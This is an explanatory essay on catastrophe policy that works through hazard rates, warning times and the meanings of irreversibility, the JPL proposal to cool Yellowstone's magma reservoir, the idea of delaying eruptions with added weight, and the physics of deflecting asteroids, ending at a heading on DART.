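# Slow prevention and sudden disasters: irreversibility and mismatched timescales in catastrophe policy

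## Hazard rates, warning times and the meanings of irreversible

Catastrophe policy deals with rare events that could kill millions of people or damage civilisation as a whole, such as very large volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and pandemics. One of its lasting difficulties is a mismatch of timescales, since a disaster may be over in days but take centuries to prevent. About 760,000 years ago, an eruption in eastern California threw out more than 600 cubic kilometres of magma. Hildreth and Wilson (2007), in *Compositional Zoning of the Bishop Tuff*, worked out from the layers of ash and pumice that it took less than six days. *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work* (Cowboy State Daily, 2024) describes a study on preventing such eruptions that four scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California submitted to NASA in 2015. Their plan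 to cool the magma under Yellowstone, in the western United States, would take hundreds or even thousands of years, according to BBC Science Focus' *How to stop a volcano*.

Anyone considering a project like that needs to know how likely the eruption is before the work could be finished, how much warning people would get, and which mistakes they could correct later.

### The chance of a disaster over time

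The hazard rate is the chance per year that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The return period is the average time between events of a given size. If the hazard rate is small and constant, the return period is one divided by that rate. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that supereruptions, the largest class of explosive eruption, have a return period of 17,000 years worldwide, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.00006 per year.

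To get from a yearly rate to the chance over a longer period, start with the chance of nothing happening. Write λ for the hazard rate. The chance of getting through one year without the event is about 1 − λ. The chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, which for small λ comes very close to e^(−λT). What remains is the chance of at least one event:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

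With a return period of 17,000 years, λT over one century is 100/17,000, or 0.0059, and P is about 0.6%. Over 10,000 years, λT is 0.59 and P is about 44%. A risk that is very small over one lifetime is therefore close to even over the longest projects. λT alone is a good estimate of the probability for a century, but for 10,000 years it gives 59%, which is too high because λT is the expected number of eruptions and some 10,000-year spans would contain two or more. Over one return period the chance is 63%, so more than a third of all 17,000-year spans would pass with no supereruption.

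Rougier and colleagues prefer to quote yearly chances because non-experts often misread return periods. The usual mistake is to think a disaster is "due" once the average interval has passed. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, examined 2,550 eruptions and found that the gaps between eruptions of similar size follow the pattern expected from a constant rate. Under a constant rate, the time since the last eruption does not affect next year's chance. Global Challenges Foundation's *Supervolcanic eruption* dates the last supereruption, in New Zealand, to 26,500 years ago, well beyond the estimated average interval of 17,000 years. That does not make another overdue, and if the estimated rate is right, about one gap in five would last at least 26,500 years.

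The constant rate is an assumption that some have questioned. Rampino (2002), in *Supereruptions as a Threat to Civilizations on Earth-like Planets*, pointed to evidence that eruptions cluster when ice sheets and sea levels change. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, later used ice cores to show that eruptions were fairly steady in frequency from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago, apart from a rise in the Greenland record as the northern ice sheets melted. A constant rate looks like a fair approximation for worldwide planning.

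### How often very large eruptions happen

Volcanologists rate explosive eruptions on a magnitude scale, where each step up means ten times the erupted mass. Supereruptions are those of magnitude 8 or more, with at least a trillion tonnes of erupted material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused the "year without a summer" in Europe and North America, had a magnitude of about 7.

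The main estimates differ largely because the geological record is incomplete. Rougier and colleagues took 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years and allowed for geologists' tendency to round magnitudes to whole numbers and for the greater chance that older eruptions are missing. They then fitted a smooth curve relating size to frequency. Their database holds only four eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5, but the curve implies that about eight more are undiscovered. Papale deliberately left the record uncorrected and used a related scale based on volume, on which fewer than 30 eruptions in just over two million years reach the top class. Lin and colleagues used volcanic sulphate in ice from Greenland and Antarctica instead of rock deposits. They estimated how strongly each eruption had cooled the climate and counted those that exceeded Tambora or at least matched the New Zealand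 supereruption. Rampino relied on an older count of the craters that supereruptions leave behind.

| Estimate | Tambora-sized: return period | Chance in a century | Supereruption: return period | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rougier and colleagues | 1,200 years (680 to 2,100) | 8% | 17,000 years (5,200 to 48,000) | 0.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | about 625 years | 15% | about 14,000 years | 0.7% |
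| Papale | about 2,800 years | 3.5% | about 78,000 years | 0.1% |
| Rampino | not given | not given | about 50,000 years | 0.2% |

Erosion and burial may have hidden many old deposits, which could explain Papale's long intervals. Ice preserves evidence of eruptions more evenly, and the ice-core estimate is close to 17,000 years, but it is based on only three eruptions in an effective 43,000 years of record. Three eruptions are consistent with an average interval of anywhere from roughly 5,000 to 70,000 years, so 17,000 is a reasonable working estimate that could be off by about a factor of three in either direction. Across the range that Rougier and colleagues give, the chance of such an eruption is 0.2% to 1.9% over a century and 19% to 85% over 10,000 years.

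*The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani, 2023) mistakenly gives an interval of 17,000 years for "Tambora-sized" eruptions, citing both Rougier and Lin. That figure is for supereruptions, and the two studies found that eruptions like Tambora happen 14 to 27 times more often. The University of Birmingham quotes Mani giving a much higher chance, one in six for a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years, which agrees with the ice-core rate.

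These global rates combine the rates of many volcanoes, so a project at one volcano can remove only that volcano's share. Yellowstone's share is very hard to estimate. The US Geological Survey (USGS) calculates an average of about 725,000 years between Yellowstone's great eruptions, but calls the figure "meaningless" because it is based on two intervals. USGS scientists are not convinced that another catastrophic eruption will ever happen there.

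### Onset, warning, completion and latest start

Hazard rates describe how often a disaster comes. Whether anyone can do something about it depends on four further quantities:

- **Onset time** is how long a disaster takes from its start to its main damage.
- **Warning time** is the time between the first reliable sign of a disaster and its start.
- **Completion time** is how long a preventive project must run before it gives its full protection.
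- **Latest start date** is the last moment at which a measure can begin and still work.

A project that protects nobody until it is finished has to start early enough to be completed before the disaster. If completing it takes longer than the warning lasts, starting at the first sign of disaster is too late. People then have to start based on the hazard rate alone.

Supereruptions fit this description. *The Year Leading to a Supereruption* (Gualda and Sutton, 2016) estimates that their onset takes between days and a few months. Much of the harm would come later. Rampino expects the worst harm to come from the loss of one or more growing seasons, as ash and sulphuric acid droplets dim the sunlight and cool the planet.

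Warning time is harder to establish because nobody has ever monitored the approach of a supereruption with instruments. Gualda and Sutton looked for evidence in quartz crystals from the Californian eruption. The crystals have titanium-rich rims, and the boundary between rim and core blurs at a known rate while the crystal stays hot, so a sharp boundary means the rim grew shortly before the eruption. More than 70% of the rims grew in less than a year, and the median growth time was about four days. Gualda and Sutton interpret the rims as a sign of falling pressure in the magma, the last stage before eruption.

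Other work gives far longer times. *Yellowstone Supervolcano May Rumble to Life Faster Than Thought* (Jaggard, 2017) reports mineral evidence that critical changes built up over decades before Yellowstone's last supereruption. EarthSky describes computer models with run-ups of hundreds to thousands of years. These results conflict less than they seem to, since fresh magma may enter a reservoir long before the pressure drops. The first *reliable* sign is what matters for policy. Cassidy and colleagues note that volcanologists cannot tell from a volcano's unrest how large the eruption will be, so decades of swelling ground might precede a catastrophe or a modest lava flow. According to USGS's *How far in advance could scientists predict an eruption*, most scientists think the build-up to a catastrophic eruption would be detectable for weeks and perhaps months to years.

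Other hazards have different combinations of the four times. In the table below, the pandemic entries are based on the course of Covid-19, and entries without a named source are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Hazard | Return period | Onset time | Warning time | Completion time | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supereruption | 17,000 years (Rougier and colleagues) | Under 6 days in California (Hildreth and Wilson) | Weeks, perhaps months to years (USGS) | Hundreds to thousands of years for cooling (BBC Science Focus) | Centuries or millennia before the eruption |
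| Impact of an asteroid or comet at least 1 km wide | About 100,000 years (Rampino) | Seconds for the blast, weeks for the climate | Decades for a tracked object, possibly none for an unknown one | Years to decades for a deflection mission | Years to decades before impact |
| Pandemic | Decades | Weeks to months | Days to weeks | About 11 months from genome to first authorised vaccines | About a year before the virus spreads |
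| Ice-sheet loss | None: a single long process | Centuries to millennia | Decades or more | Decades to end greenhouse gas emissions | Before warming passes a threshold of uncertain level |

Asteroids are the most favourable case because the warning time for a tracked object can be longer than the time needed to prevent an impact. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead, and NASA's DART mission, which Cassidy and colleagues mention, has already shifted the path of one asteroid. Ice-sheet disasters unfold slowly, but the latest date for starting prevention may pass long before most of the damage is visible.

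### Prevention, preparedness and relief

Prevention means stopping a disaster from happening. Preparedness means getting ready to limit its harm, and relief means helping and rebuilding afterwards. Prevention lowers λ, while preparedness and relief leave λ unchanged but reduce the harm each event causes.

For supereruptions, prevention would mean cooling a magma reservoir, preparedness means storing grain, and relief means shipping food to starving regions. The Global Challenges Foundation sees no current prospect of making a supereruption less likely and puts its hopes in food stockpiles and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. In 2002, Rampino put the world's grain stocks at about two months' supply, but a supereruption might spoil harvests for several years.

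Preparedness usually takes much less time than prevention but can still take longer than the warning period. Farmers cannot grow several years' worth of spare grain in a few weeks. Some measures fit more than one category. Cassidy and colleagues discuss aircraft that would spread substances after an eruption to clear its sulphate from the upper atmosphere. Developing the aircraft beforehand is preparedness, but flying them would limit a disaster already under way.

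### Three things called irreversible

Arguments about when to act often turn on the word "irreversible", which covers three separate matters.

Damage is physically irreversible if nobody can undo it on any timescale people can plan for. Rampino cites a prediction that half the world's temperate forests would die after an eruption the size of Toba's in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. The cooling from the eruption would fade within several years and forests can grow back, but any species that died out in the cold would be permanently lost.

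A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can recover if a project turns out to be unneeded. Suppose a government drills deep cooling wells into a volcano that was never going to erupt. It can sell the pumps, but the holes are worth nothing to anyone else. A grain reserve is different because people can eat or sell most of it if no disaster happens. Option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, matters here because permanent damage is a reason to act early, while sunk costs are a reason to wait.

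Some commitments are irreversible in another way, because people can stop but cannot stop safely. Cassidy and colleagues describe the example of Kelud, a volcano in Indonesia. In 1919 it erupted through its crater lake, causing mudflows that killed more than 5,000 people. Engineers then drilled tunnels to drain the lake, finishing in 1926. When the volcano erupted again in 1951, the lake held 90% less water and the mudflows were smaller. But that eruption blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, a sizeable lake formed again, and in 1966 mudflows killed 300 people. The tunnels were a maintained measure, one that protects only while people keep it up, and the old danger returned once the drainage failed. Stopping can also create a new danger, as with termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if large-scale solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) stopped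 suddenly and did not restart.

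## A project of thousands of years: cooling the Yellowstone magma reservoir

The plan to cool Yellowstone came out of planetary defence, the field that deals with asteroid and comet threats. Brian Wilcox, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had served on a NASA advisory group on the subject. He and three co-authors turned to volcanoes in their 2015 study, *Defending Human Civilization from Supervolcanic Eruptions*, because supereruptions "occur more frequently than large asteroid or comet impacts" (quoted by Snopes) of similar severity. Volcanologists did not review the study, according to Cowboy State Daily, and it became public only because Wilcox mentioned it to the BBC in 2017. He describes it as a thought experiment, and NASA has never planned to carry it out.

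### How the cooling would work

Magma can erupt only if enough of it is liquid, so cooling a reservoir far enough makes it harmless. Wilcox and colleagues treated the problem as a budget of heat coming in and going out. Heat enters Yellowstone's reservoir from below, where a hotspot (an upwelling of hot rock from deep in the Earth) keeps sending up fresh magma. Groundwater carries part of the heat to the surface, where it feeds the geysers and hot springs. The rest builds up. The rate at which stored heat changes is therefore:

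heat from below − heat lost through hot water − heat removed by wells

Wilcox estimates that Yellowstone naturally loses about 6 gigawatts (GW) of heat. BBC Science Focus reports that hot groundwater absorbs more than two-thirds of the magma's heat. If the share is about two-thirds, roughly 9 GW enters the reservoir and 3 GW stays there, so wells that removed more than 3 GW would start to cool it.

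The study proposed a ring of 160 geothermal power stations around the caldera, the crater left by the last great eruption. According to The New Atlantis, each station would have two wells that stop just short of the magma. Most accounts give a depth of about 10 km. Operators would pump cold water down one well, and the rock would heat it to about 350 °C before it returned through the other to drive a turbine. Cowboy State Daily mistakes this figure for the temperature the volcano itself would reach. As the rock near the wells cooled, it would yield less heat, so builders would need a new, smaller ring closer to the centre about every fifty years.

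In NBC News Clone's *Scientists Hatch Bold Plan to Save Planet From Supervolcano*, a copy of a 2017 news story, Wilcox says it would be safest to approach the magma slowly, from the sides and from beneath. Drilling from above could crack the reservoir's roof and set off an eruption. But fresh magma rising from below could destroy wells drilled from beneath and reheat the reservoir, according to IFLScience's *NASA Wants To Drill Into Yellowstone Supervolcano* (2017).

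Press reports differ on what the plan's 35% figure means. IFLScience and BBC Science Focus took it to mean that the reservoir has to become 35% cooler, while BBC Future, which first reported the plan, described a 35% increase in the heat flowing out. The heat budget supports BBC Future's version. Adding 35% to the natural loss of 6 GW would remove another 2.1 GW, which is most of the surplus. If the 35% is instead a share of the heat arriving, it comes to about 3.2 GW, which is the whole surplus. Removing either amount would roughly stop heat from building up. A 35% fall in temperature makes much less sense as a threshold. Magma of Yellowstone's explosive kind is at about 800 °C and is almost entirely solid by about 700 °C, so it would lose its ability to erupt long before it was 35% cooler.

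### How long it would take

Stopping the build-up would leave all the existing heat in place. To drain it, Wilcox and colleagues proposed extracting much more heat, enough to generate about 3.5 GW of electricity. (Hall (2018) gives the figure as 5 GW in *Yellowstone Supervolcano Could Be an Energy Source. But Should It?*) Geothermal plants typically turn between a tenth and a fifth of the heat they collect into electricity, so even efficient plants would need about 20 GW of heat to generate 3.5 GW. The reservoir naturally gains a net 3 GW, so it would lose about 17 GW overall.

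How long the cooling takes depends on how much rock has to cool. A kilogram of magma releases about a million joules as it solidifies and cools by several hundred degrees. We can use this figure to check the study's timescales.

| Goal | Stored heat to remove | Time at a net loss of 17 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the build-up | None | As soon as the wells remove 3 GW |
| Drain the heat of an eruption like Yellowstone's last great one (1,000 cubic km) | 2.5 × 10²¹ joules | About 5,000 years |
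| Drain the heat of the eruption assumed in the study (10 trillion tonnes) | 10²² joules | About 19,000 years |
| Cool the whole reservoir (10,000 cubic km) | 2.5 × 10²² joules | About 47,000 years |

The study estimates that draining the energy of one eruption would take roughly 16,000 years and cooling the whole reservoir under 50,000. Both figures are sound, although the assumed eruption, whose size comes from Cowboy State Daily, is about four times as large as Yellowstone's last great one. The "hundreds of years" in some press reports is wrong, because after 300 years the wells would have removed less than 1% of the reservoir's heat. Wilcox told Snopes that people would have to keep up the effort for thousands of years, and that it would do essentially nothing about an eruption due within a few human lifetimes.

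The project is slow mainly because heat moves slowly through rock. In a time t, heat travels by conduction a distance of about √(κt), where κ measures how readily rock conducts heat and is about 30 square metres per year. In fifty years that comes to about 40 metres. In the study's plan, the cooled zone advances towards the magma at a similar pace, about one metre a year, or 50 metres for each ring. Because of the square root, building new rings four times as often would only double the speed where conduction sets the pace. This limits how much time could be saved by building more and larger power stations, which The New Atlantis suggests could greatly shorten the project.

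The caldera measures roughly 48 by 72 km, so the cooled zone would have to advance about 24 km from the nearest edges to reach the middle. At 50 metres per ring, that would take nearly 500 rings, and a project lasting the full 50,000 years would need about 1,000. Even if the physics works, it is a separate question whether any society could complete hundreds of rebuilds.

If work on full-scale cooling stopped, the reservoir would regain heat at 3 GW after losing it at 17 GW, so each year of cooling would take almost six years to undo. Full-scale cooling is therefore a cumulative measure, meaning that its progress remains if people stop. A smaller project that removed only the 3 GW surplus would be a maintained measure, because heat would start building up again as soon as the project closed.

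### What it would cost

The study's $3.46 billion price covers only the initial investment, which is one ring of stations out of hundreds. That is about $22 million per station for two extremely deep wells and a power plant, or almost exactly one dollar per watt of electricity. The dollar-per-watt figure looks more like a round-number assumption than an estimate of what wells at the limit of drilling technology would cost.

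Wilcox expected to sell the electricity for about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A ring running constantly at 3.5 GW would then earn about $3.1 billion a year and repay its construction cost in little over a year. No ordinary power project repays its cost nearly that fast, which is another sign that the estimate is too low. Michael Poland, the USGS geophysicist in charge of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, told Cowboy State Daily that such estimates are "always off by about a factor of 100" and that the power would not pay for the work. At 100 times the original estimate, a ring would cost $346 billion and earn only about $153 billion in its fifty years. It would break even at about 44 times the estimate, before counting interest, running costs and the lower prices that power stations often receive. The project could therefore cost far more than $3.46 billion and still support itself, but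 nobody has shown that it would.

### Yellowstone's own odds

USGS puts the chance of a Yellowstone supereruption at one in 730,000 a year, according to Fortune (2017). This figure comes from the average gap between the volcano's three largest eruptions, which older sources date to 2.1 million, 1.3 million and 640,000 years ago, so it has the same weakness as a similar average of 725,000 years that USGS itself calls meaningless. IFLScience wrongly applies the figure to "any eruption", because Yellowstone has also produced many lava flows, the latest about 70,000 years ago.

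The figure may be too high even for supereruptions. USGS's *Questions About Drilling at Yellowstone* counts only two of the three great eruptions as supereruptions. If those two were the first and the last, they were almost 1.5 million years apart, which would halve the rate.

If the annual chance of a great eruption at Yellowstone is one in 730,000, the chance is about 0.014%, or one in 7,300, in a century and 6.6% over the 50,000 years of the cooling project. If supereruptions occur worldwide once every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one somewhere on Earth during the project is about 95%. Yellowstone would account for only about 2% of the worldwide rate, so completing the project would leave nearly all of the global danger in place.

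USGS is less worried about the global danger and suggests that the next supereruption anywhere is arguably more than 100,000 years away. That is hard to reconcile with the published rates. With a return period of 17,000 years, the chance of no supereruption in 100,000 years is 0.3%, and even with Papale's much longer interval it is only 28%.

### Is there anything to defuse?

The best argument against starting work at Yellowstone is that its magma does not seem able to produce a great eruption. Poland, in *Why can't we drill Yellowstone to stop eruptions and make power?*, describes two reservoirs, one 5 to 17 km down and the other 20 to 50 km down. Both are mush, a mixture of solid rock, crystals, melt and gas. Seismic waves, which travel more slowly through melt, suggest that the upper reservoir is 5–15% molten and the lower one 2–5%. Air & Space Magazine's *A Surprising Amount of Magma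 Is Under Yellowstone's Supervolcano* reports that sharper imaging later found more melt than earlier surveys had. USGS's *Can we drill into Yellowstone to stop it from erupting?*, updated in August 2025, still describes the reservoir as too crystalline to erupt on a grand scale.

When thick ice melts, the pressure on the magma below falls, which makes an eruption easier. Large lava flows followed earlier ice ages at Yellowstone, but only steam and hot-water explosions have followed the most recent one. *Mechanics of magma chamber with the implication of the effect of CO2* (2018) takes this as a sign that the magma system is thermally stable or decaying. If so, there may be no 3 GW surplus, and the reservoir may already be cooling by itself.

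*Monitoring a Supervolcano in Repose* points to continued danger. Yellowstone releases so much heat and carbon dioxide that large amounts of basalt, a very hot magma from the mantle, must still be arriving and keeping the upper reservoir hot. The reservoir could nonetheless be stable if heat leaves as fast as it comes in. The net heat gain is one of the least certain numbers in the plan because it is a small difference between two large, poorly measured flows.

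Heat may also arrive in bursts. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2017) reported research which found that the magma behind the Californian eruption of about 760,000 years ago had long been stored in a cool, crystalline state and needed a huge infusion of heat before it could erupt. Yellowstone's present condition therefore does not guarantee its condition in the distant future. If its next great eruption starts the same way, cooling the reservoir would still help, because colder magma would need more heat to erupt, but nobody knows how much it would help. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledged such gaps and concluded that scientists needed to resolve unknowns about how eruptions work before anyone tried to engineer a solution.

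### Objections to the drilling itself

Drilling into a volcano to let the pressure out, as people often suggest, would not work because the pockets of melt and gas connect so poorly that even a hundred holes would reach very few of them. Poland compares it to poking a hole in a balloon full of mostly solid cement. The cooling plan does not depend on releasing pressure, and heat travels through mush whether or not the pockets connect.

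Boreholes near magma also get blocked, both by magma that flows in and freezes and by minerals that crystallise out of the hot fluids. Drillers on Kīlauea in Hawaii hit magma by accident in 2005, and it flowed into the hole and froze, quickly closing it. Much the same happened at Krafla in Iceland in 2009, and drillers in Kenya accidentally hit magma in 2011.

These accidents suggest that drilling a narrow hole into a magma body does not necessarily set off an eruption, but they provide little evidence about the effect of cooling a vast reservoir for centuries. Under the JPL plan, sealing would be a recurring expense at hundreds of wells, and the plan could fail if wells clogged faster than crews could clear or replace them. Scientists now want to drill into the Krafla magma on purpose and leave instruments there, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

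Poland's best-known objection is that the hotspot keeps supplying heat, which he likens to cooling a pot of boiling water with droplets of cold water while the burner is still on. Klemetti, in *No, NASA Isn't Going to Drill to Stop Yellowstone from Erupting*, also argues that new magma from below would probably overwhelm the cooling. But a pot on a lit burner does cool if something removes heat faster than the burner adds it, and the plan would remove about 20 GW while 9 GW arrived. In the worst case, the wells would intercept all the heat that now escapes through the springs, leaving a net loss of 11 GW, and cooling the whole reservoir would take about 72,000 years. If the 9 GW estimate is roughly right, continuing heat only makes the project longer, but a sustained supply of more than 20 GW would defeat it.

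Klemetti, a volcanologist, also notes that the magma starts at least 8 to 10 km down, while the deepest holes ever drilled barely reach that far and are less than a foot wide. He says that removing even a small part of the magma's heat would take as much water as one of the Great Lakes holds. Poland thinks the water would have to come from aquifers across the central United States.

The plan recirculates its water, so its demand for new water depends on how much leaks away. Carrying 20 GW of heat at 350 °C takes about 14 cubic metres of water per second. If a tenth of that leaked into the rock, the system would need about 45 million cubic metres of new water a year. Over 50,000 years, that is almost five times the volume of Lake Erie, so Klemetti's scale is right for the whole project. The yearly demand is closer to that of a medium-sized city, which would be a serious burden in a dry region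 but would not require draining the aquifers of the central United States.

### Could cooling cause the eruption?

The most serious physical objection is that drilling and cooling might trigger the eruption they are meant to prevent. Magma contains dissolved water, carbon dioxide and sulphur gases. When the pressure drops, the gases form bubbles, as in a newly opened bottle of soda. Freezing can also cause bubbles to form, because growing crystals take in very little gas, so the gas becomes more concentrated in the remaining melt. The bubbles take up room, which raises the pressure and drives magma upward.

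Poland refers specifically to *rapid* depressurisation and freezing. Cooling that advances a metre a year might give the gas time to seep out, and Yellowstone's thick lava flows came from magma that had already lost its gas. In 1959 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck the region, and in National Geographic's *Harnessing the power of Yellowstone’s supervolcano* (2022) Poland compares it to a nuclear weapon going off underground next to the magma. The reservoir did not erupt, which is reassuring about sudden shaking, but centuries of cooling would stress the rock differently and might leave pockets of gas-rich melt.

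Wilcox told BBC Science Focus that it would be "foolish" to attempt the project unless thorough modelling showed that the chance of triggering an eruption was "almost zero". The chance would have to be that small because the natural risk is only one in 7,300 per century, and the project would barely reduce it in its first hundred years. If drilling added even a one-in-1,000 chance of an eruption in that time, the people who started it would face about eight times their previous risk. No existing model of a magma reservoir can rule out a probability that small, and this objection is enough to reject the plan until one can.

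### The law and the geysers

The Geothermal Steam Act of 1970, as amended in 1988, explicitly bars geothermal development in Yellowstone and requires the Department of the Interior to preserve features such as Old Faithful. The law is a minor obstacle to a project lasting thousands of years, because Congress could change it. The risk to the geysers is a larger obstacle, because damage to them can be irreversible.

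The Wairakei basin in New Zealand had 70 geysers until a geothermal plant opened nearby in 1958. Hall reports that all 70 are gone, along with 240 hot springs. The country as a whole had more than 220 geysers in the 1950s and only 55 by the 1990s. Some damage is avoidable if people act in time. At Whakarewarewa, another geothermal field, geyser activity declined while hotels drew off hot water, until the city council limited how much they could take.

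The JPL plan would use deeper rock than ordinary geothermal plants do. Maria Richards, who coordinates a geothermal laboratory in Dallas, told Hall that deep wells at the park's edge could bypass the water that feeds the geysers, though she does not want anyone to drill there. Poland thinks that even development outside the park would probably affect features inside it. The plan's rings also move inward, so wells that began outside the park would eventually have to pass beneath it. If the plan fully succeeded in cooling the reservoir, it would remove the geysers' heat source and eventually destroy these legally protected features, even if every well avoided their water.

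### Holding an eruption down with weight

Cooling the magma is one of many ideas for preventing a supereruption. In *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*, Denkenberger and Blair (2018) listed 64 ways to prevent or weaken one, 49 of them new. The two they considered most promising would put weight on top of the magma, using either lakes behind dams or a layer of soil. They estimated that one year of effort on dams could delay an eruption by a century, and that soil would take 15 years to do the same.

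An eruption starts when the pressure in the magma exceeds what the rock above can hold. A load on the surface presses down on that rock, so the magma needs more pressure to break through. The load adds a pressure of ρgh, where ρ is its density, g is gravitational acceleration and h is its thickness.

A simplified example shows why delaying an eruption by a century might take so little work. Suppose the pressure rises steadily by 10 million pascals over the 725,000 years between great eruptions, or about 1,400 pascals per century. About 14 cm of water, or 8 cm of soil, exerts the same pressure. Covering the whole caldera with 8 cm of soil would take about 0.2 cubic km, a huge earth-moving job but one the mining industry could do.

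Real magma builds up pressure less evenly than this. One injection of basalt could add more pressure in a few years than builds up over a century in the example, and the soil would then delay the eruption very little. Denkenberger and Blair describe their analysis as accurate to within an order of magnitude, so a delay of 100 years could be 10 or 1,000. They call the delay *statistical*, meaning a shift in the average date, because nobody knows when the eruption would otherwise happen. If the chance is one in 730,000 a year, delaying the average date by a century avoids about a century's worth of risk, or 0.014%.

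The delayed eruption could be larger, because weight does not remove heat or magma. A delay of one century would hardly matter, since it would add only about 0.014% to what built up over 725,000 years. Repeating the delay for tens of thousands of years would add much more. Weight could also suppress the smaller eruptions that drain a reservoir. *Mechanics of magma chamber with the implication of the effect of CO2* suggests that regular releases of magma after ice ages may have protected Yellowstone from a major eruption. A permanent load might prevent those releases.

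A dam could also fail. If the lake drained, the pressure on the magma would drop suddenly, as it does when glaciers melt but much faster. This could help cause the eruption the lake was meant to delay, so the dam would have to be maintained. Soil needs little maintenance to stay in place, which may justify the extra years of work.

Weight could be in place within a few years, a great advantage over cooling, which would take thousands. If monitoring showed that a reservoir was filling up over decades, there might still be time to add a load.

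### The ethics of intervening

Cassidy and colleagues discuss planning horizons of centuries to millennia. On that scale, the people who pay for a project and live with its dangers are not the people it protects. Nobody can ask future generations whether they want the protection, or whether they would agree to rebuild a ring of power stations every fifty years. Cassidy and colleagues support research into such methods but not their use now, because too little is known about whether they would work and what harm they might do.

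That position fits the evidence on Yellowstone. With an annual chance of eruption of about one in 730,000, spending another century on research before deciding adds very little risk, while a mistake in drilling could kill millions of people who would otherwise have been safe. Responsibility also matters. Nobody is to blame for a natural eruption, but people would blame the drillers for one that followed years of drilling, even without proof that the drilling had caused it.

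Research on cooling magma is also useful for other volcanoes, since about twenty can produce supereruptions. Yellowstone is one of the worst places to experiment because it has famous geysers and its magma is mostly solid. Poland says there is no need to use Yellowstone for geothermal power. A small, remote volcano whose eruptions threaten few people would be a better place to learn whether cooling releases gas safely and how long wells survive near magma.

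Volcanologists disagree about how far to pursue the idea. Charles Connor of the University of South Florida calls the JPL plan "pie in the sky" for now but thinks people should explore such methods, because he sees no other answer to a supereruption. Klemetti would instead put the effort into surviving one, through seed vaults, protection of water supplies and international agreements on taking in refugees. Those measures would help after a supereruption at any volcano, including those nobody has identified as dangerous.

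## When it becomes too late to act

The latest date to start any protective measure, from developing a vaccine to cooling Yellowstone's magma, is the date people need it minus the time it takes to complete. If a vaccine takes eleven months and people need it by December, work has to start by January.

That subtraction works when the job stays the same size, but often the job grows with delay. An asteroid needs a harder push as it gets closer, and an epidemic that doubles every week leaves twice as much to do after seven days. In such cases, the latest start date is earlier than the one the subtraction gives. Ice sheets are a partial exception, because they respond so slowly that people may be able to cross a dangerous threshold and still return below it in time.

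### A small push made early

Earth moves along its orbit by its own width about every seven minutes. An asteroid on a collision course will therefore miss if it reaches the crossing point a few minutes early or late. Most deflection plans change the asteroid's speed very slightly along its direction of travel, which shifts its position by a growing distance over the following years.

*Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* (2021) gives the first half of the calculation. If the time an asteroid takes to go round the Sun changes by a small fraction α, then after a time T the asteroid is out of place by v × α × T, where v is its orbital speed. The second half comes from Kepler's laws. On a nearly circular orbit, a change in speed of Δv changes the orbit's size by a fraction 2Δv/v, and the orbital period grows as the size to the power 3/2, so α is 3Δv/v. Putting the two together:

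drift along the orbit ≈ 3 × Δv × T

If the asteroid moved in a straight line, it would drift by only Δv × T. In orbit, the drift is three times as large and in the opposite direction, because an asteroid pushed forwards moves into a larger orbit, takes longer to complete each lap and falls behind.

Earth's radius is 6,371 km, and ten years is about 316 million seconds. Moving an asteroid by one Earth radius in ten years therefore requires changing its speed by 6,371,000 ÷ (3 × 316,000,000) metres per second, or about 0.7 cm/s. With one year left, the required change is 7 cm/s.

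Those are tiny speeds, but the objects are heavy. A rocky asteroid 1 km wide weighs more than a billion tonnes, and a tenfold increase in width multiplies the mass by a thousand. Ahrens and Harris estimated that deflecting or breaking up bodies 0.1, 1 and 10 km wide would take nuclear explosions of a few kilotons, megatons and gigatons respectively, and that spacecraft would have to reach them years to decades before impact. With more time, gentler methods become possible. Painting an asteroid changes how sunlight pushes on it, and *Painting Asteroids* calculates that this could move a 50-metre object by 1,000 km in about 30 years. But if the object were heading for the centre of the Earth, it would take 200 to 300 years for the paint to make it miss.

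The rule is a rough guide that assumes a nearly circular orbit, a push along the direction of travel and enough time for at least about one orbit. The right distance is also not always one Earth radius, because it depends on where the asteroid would have hit and how strongly Earth's gravity pulls it in. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reports that some asteroids need a push ten times larger or smaller than others with the same time left.

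On a real orbit, the rule's errors can be large in both directions. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) studied how to deflect an asteroid about 60 metres wide that seemed, for a time, to have a chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032. The paths that would hit the Moon formed a band 2,628 km across. Moving the asteroid by that distance would take a velocity change of 0.22 cm/s in November 2028, but 310 cm/s fifty days before impact. The rule gives 0.7 cm/s and 20 cm/s, which is about three times too high for the early push and about fifteen times too low for the late one.

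The early push can be small because this asteroid's orbit is very elongated and in November 2028 it passes closest to the Sun, where it moves fastest and a small change in speed alters the orbit most. Fifty days before impact, there is no time left for a change in how long each orbit takes to build up. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) found that the best direction for the push also changes when very little time is left.

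An earlier close pass by Earth can matter more than any of this. Some asteroids will hit only if they first fly through a "keyhole", a small region near Earth where gravity bends their path into a later collision. Steering an asteroid away from a keyhole takes far less effort than steering it away from Earth after it has passed through. *Threat Mitigation*, a study of using a spacecraft's gravity to tow asteroids, gives the example of Apophis, which passes close to Earth in 2029. Had Apophis been heading for a keyhole, a push well before that date could have been 100,000 times smaller than one made afterwards. (Astronomers have since ruled out an Apophis impact for at least a century.) The deadline for a small push is therefore the close pass, which may come years before the impact.

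### What DART did to Dimorphos

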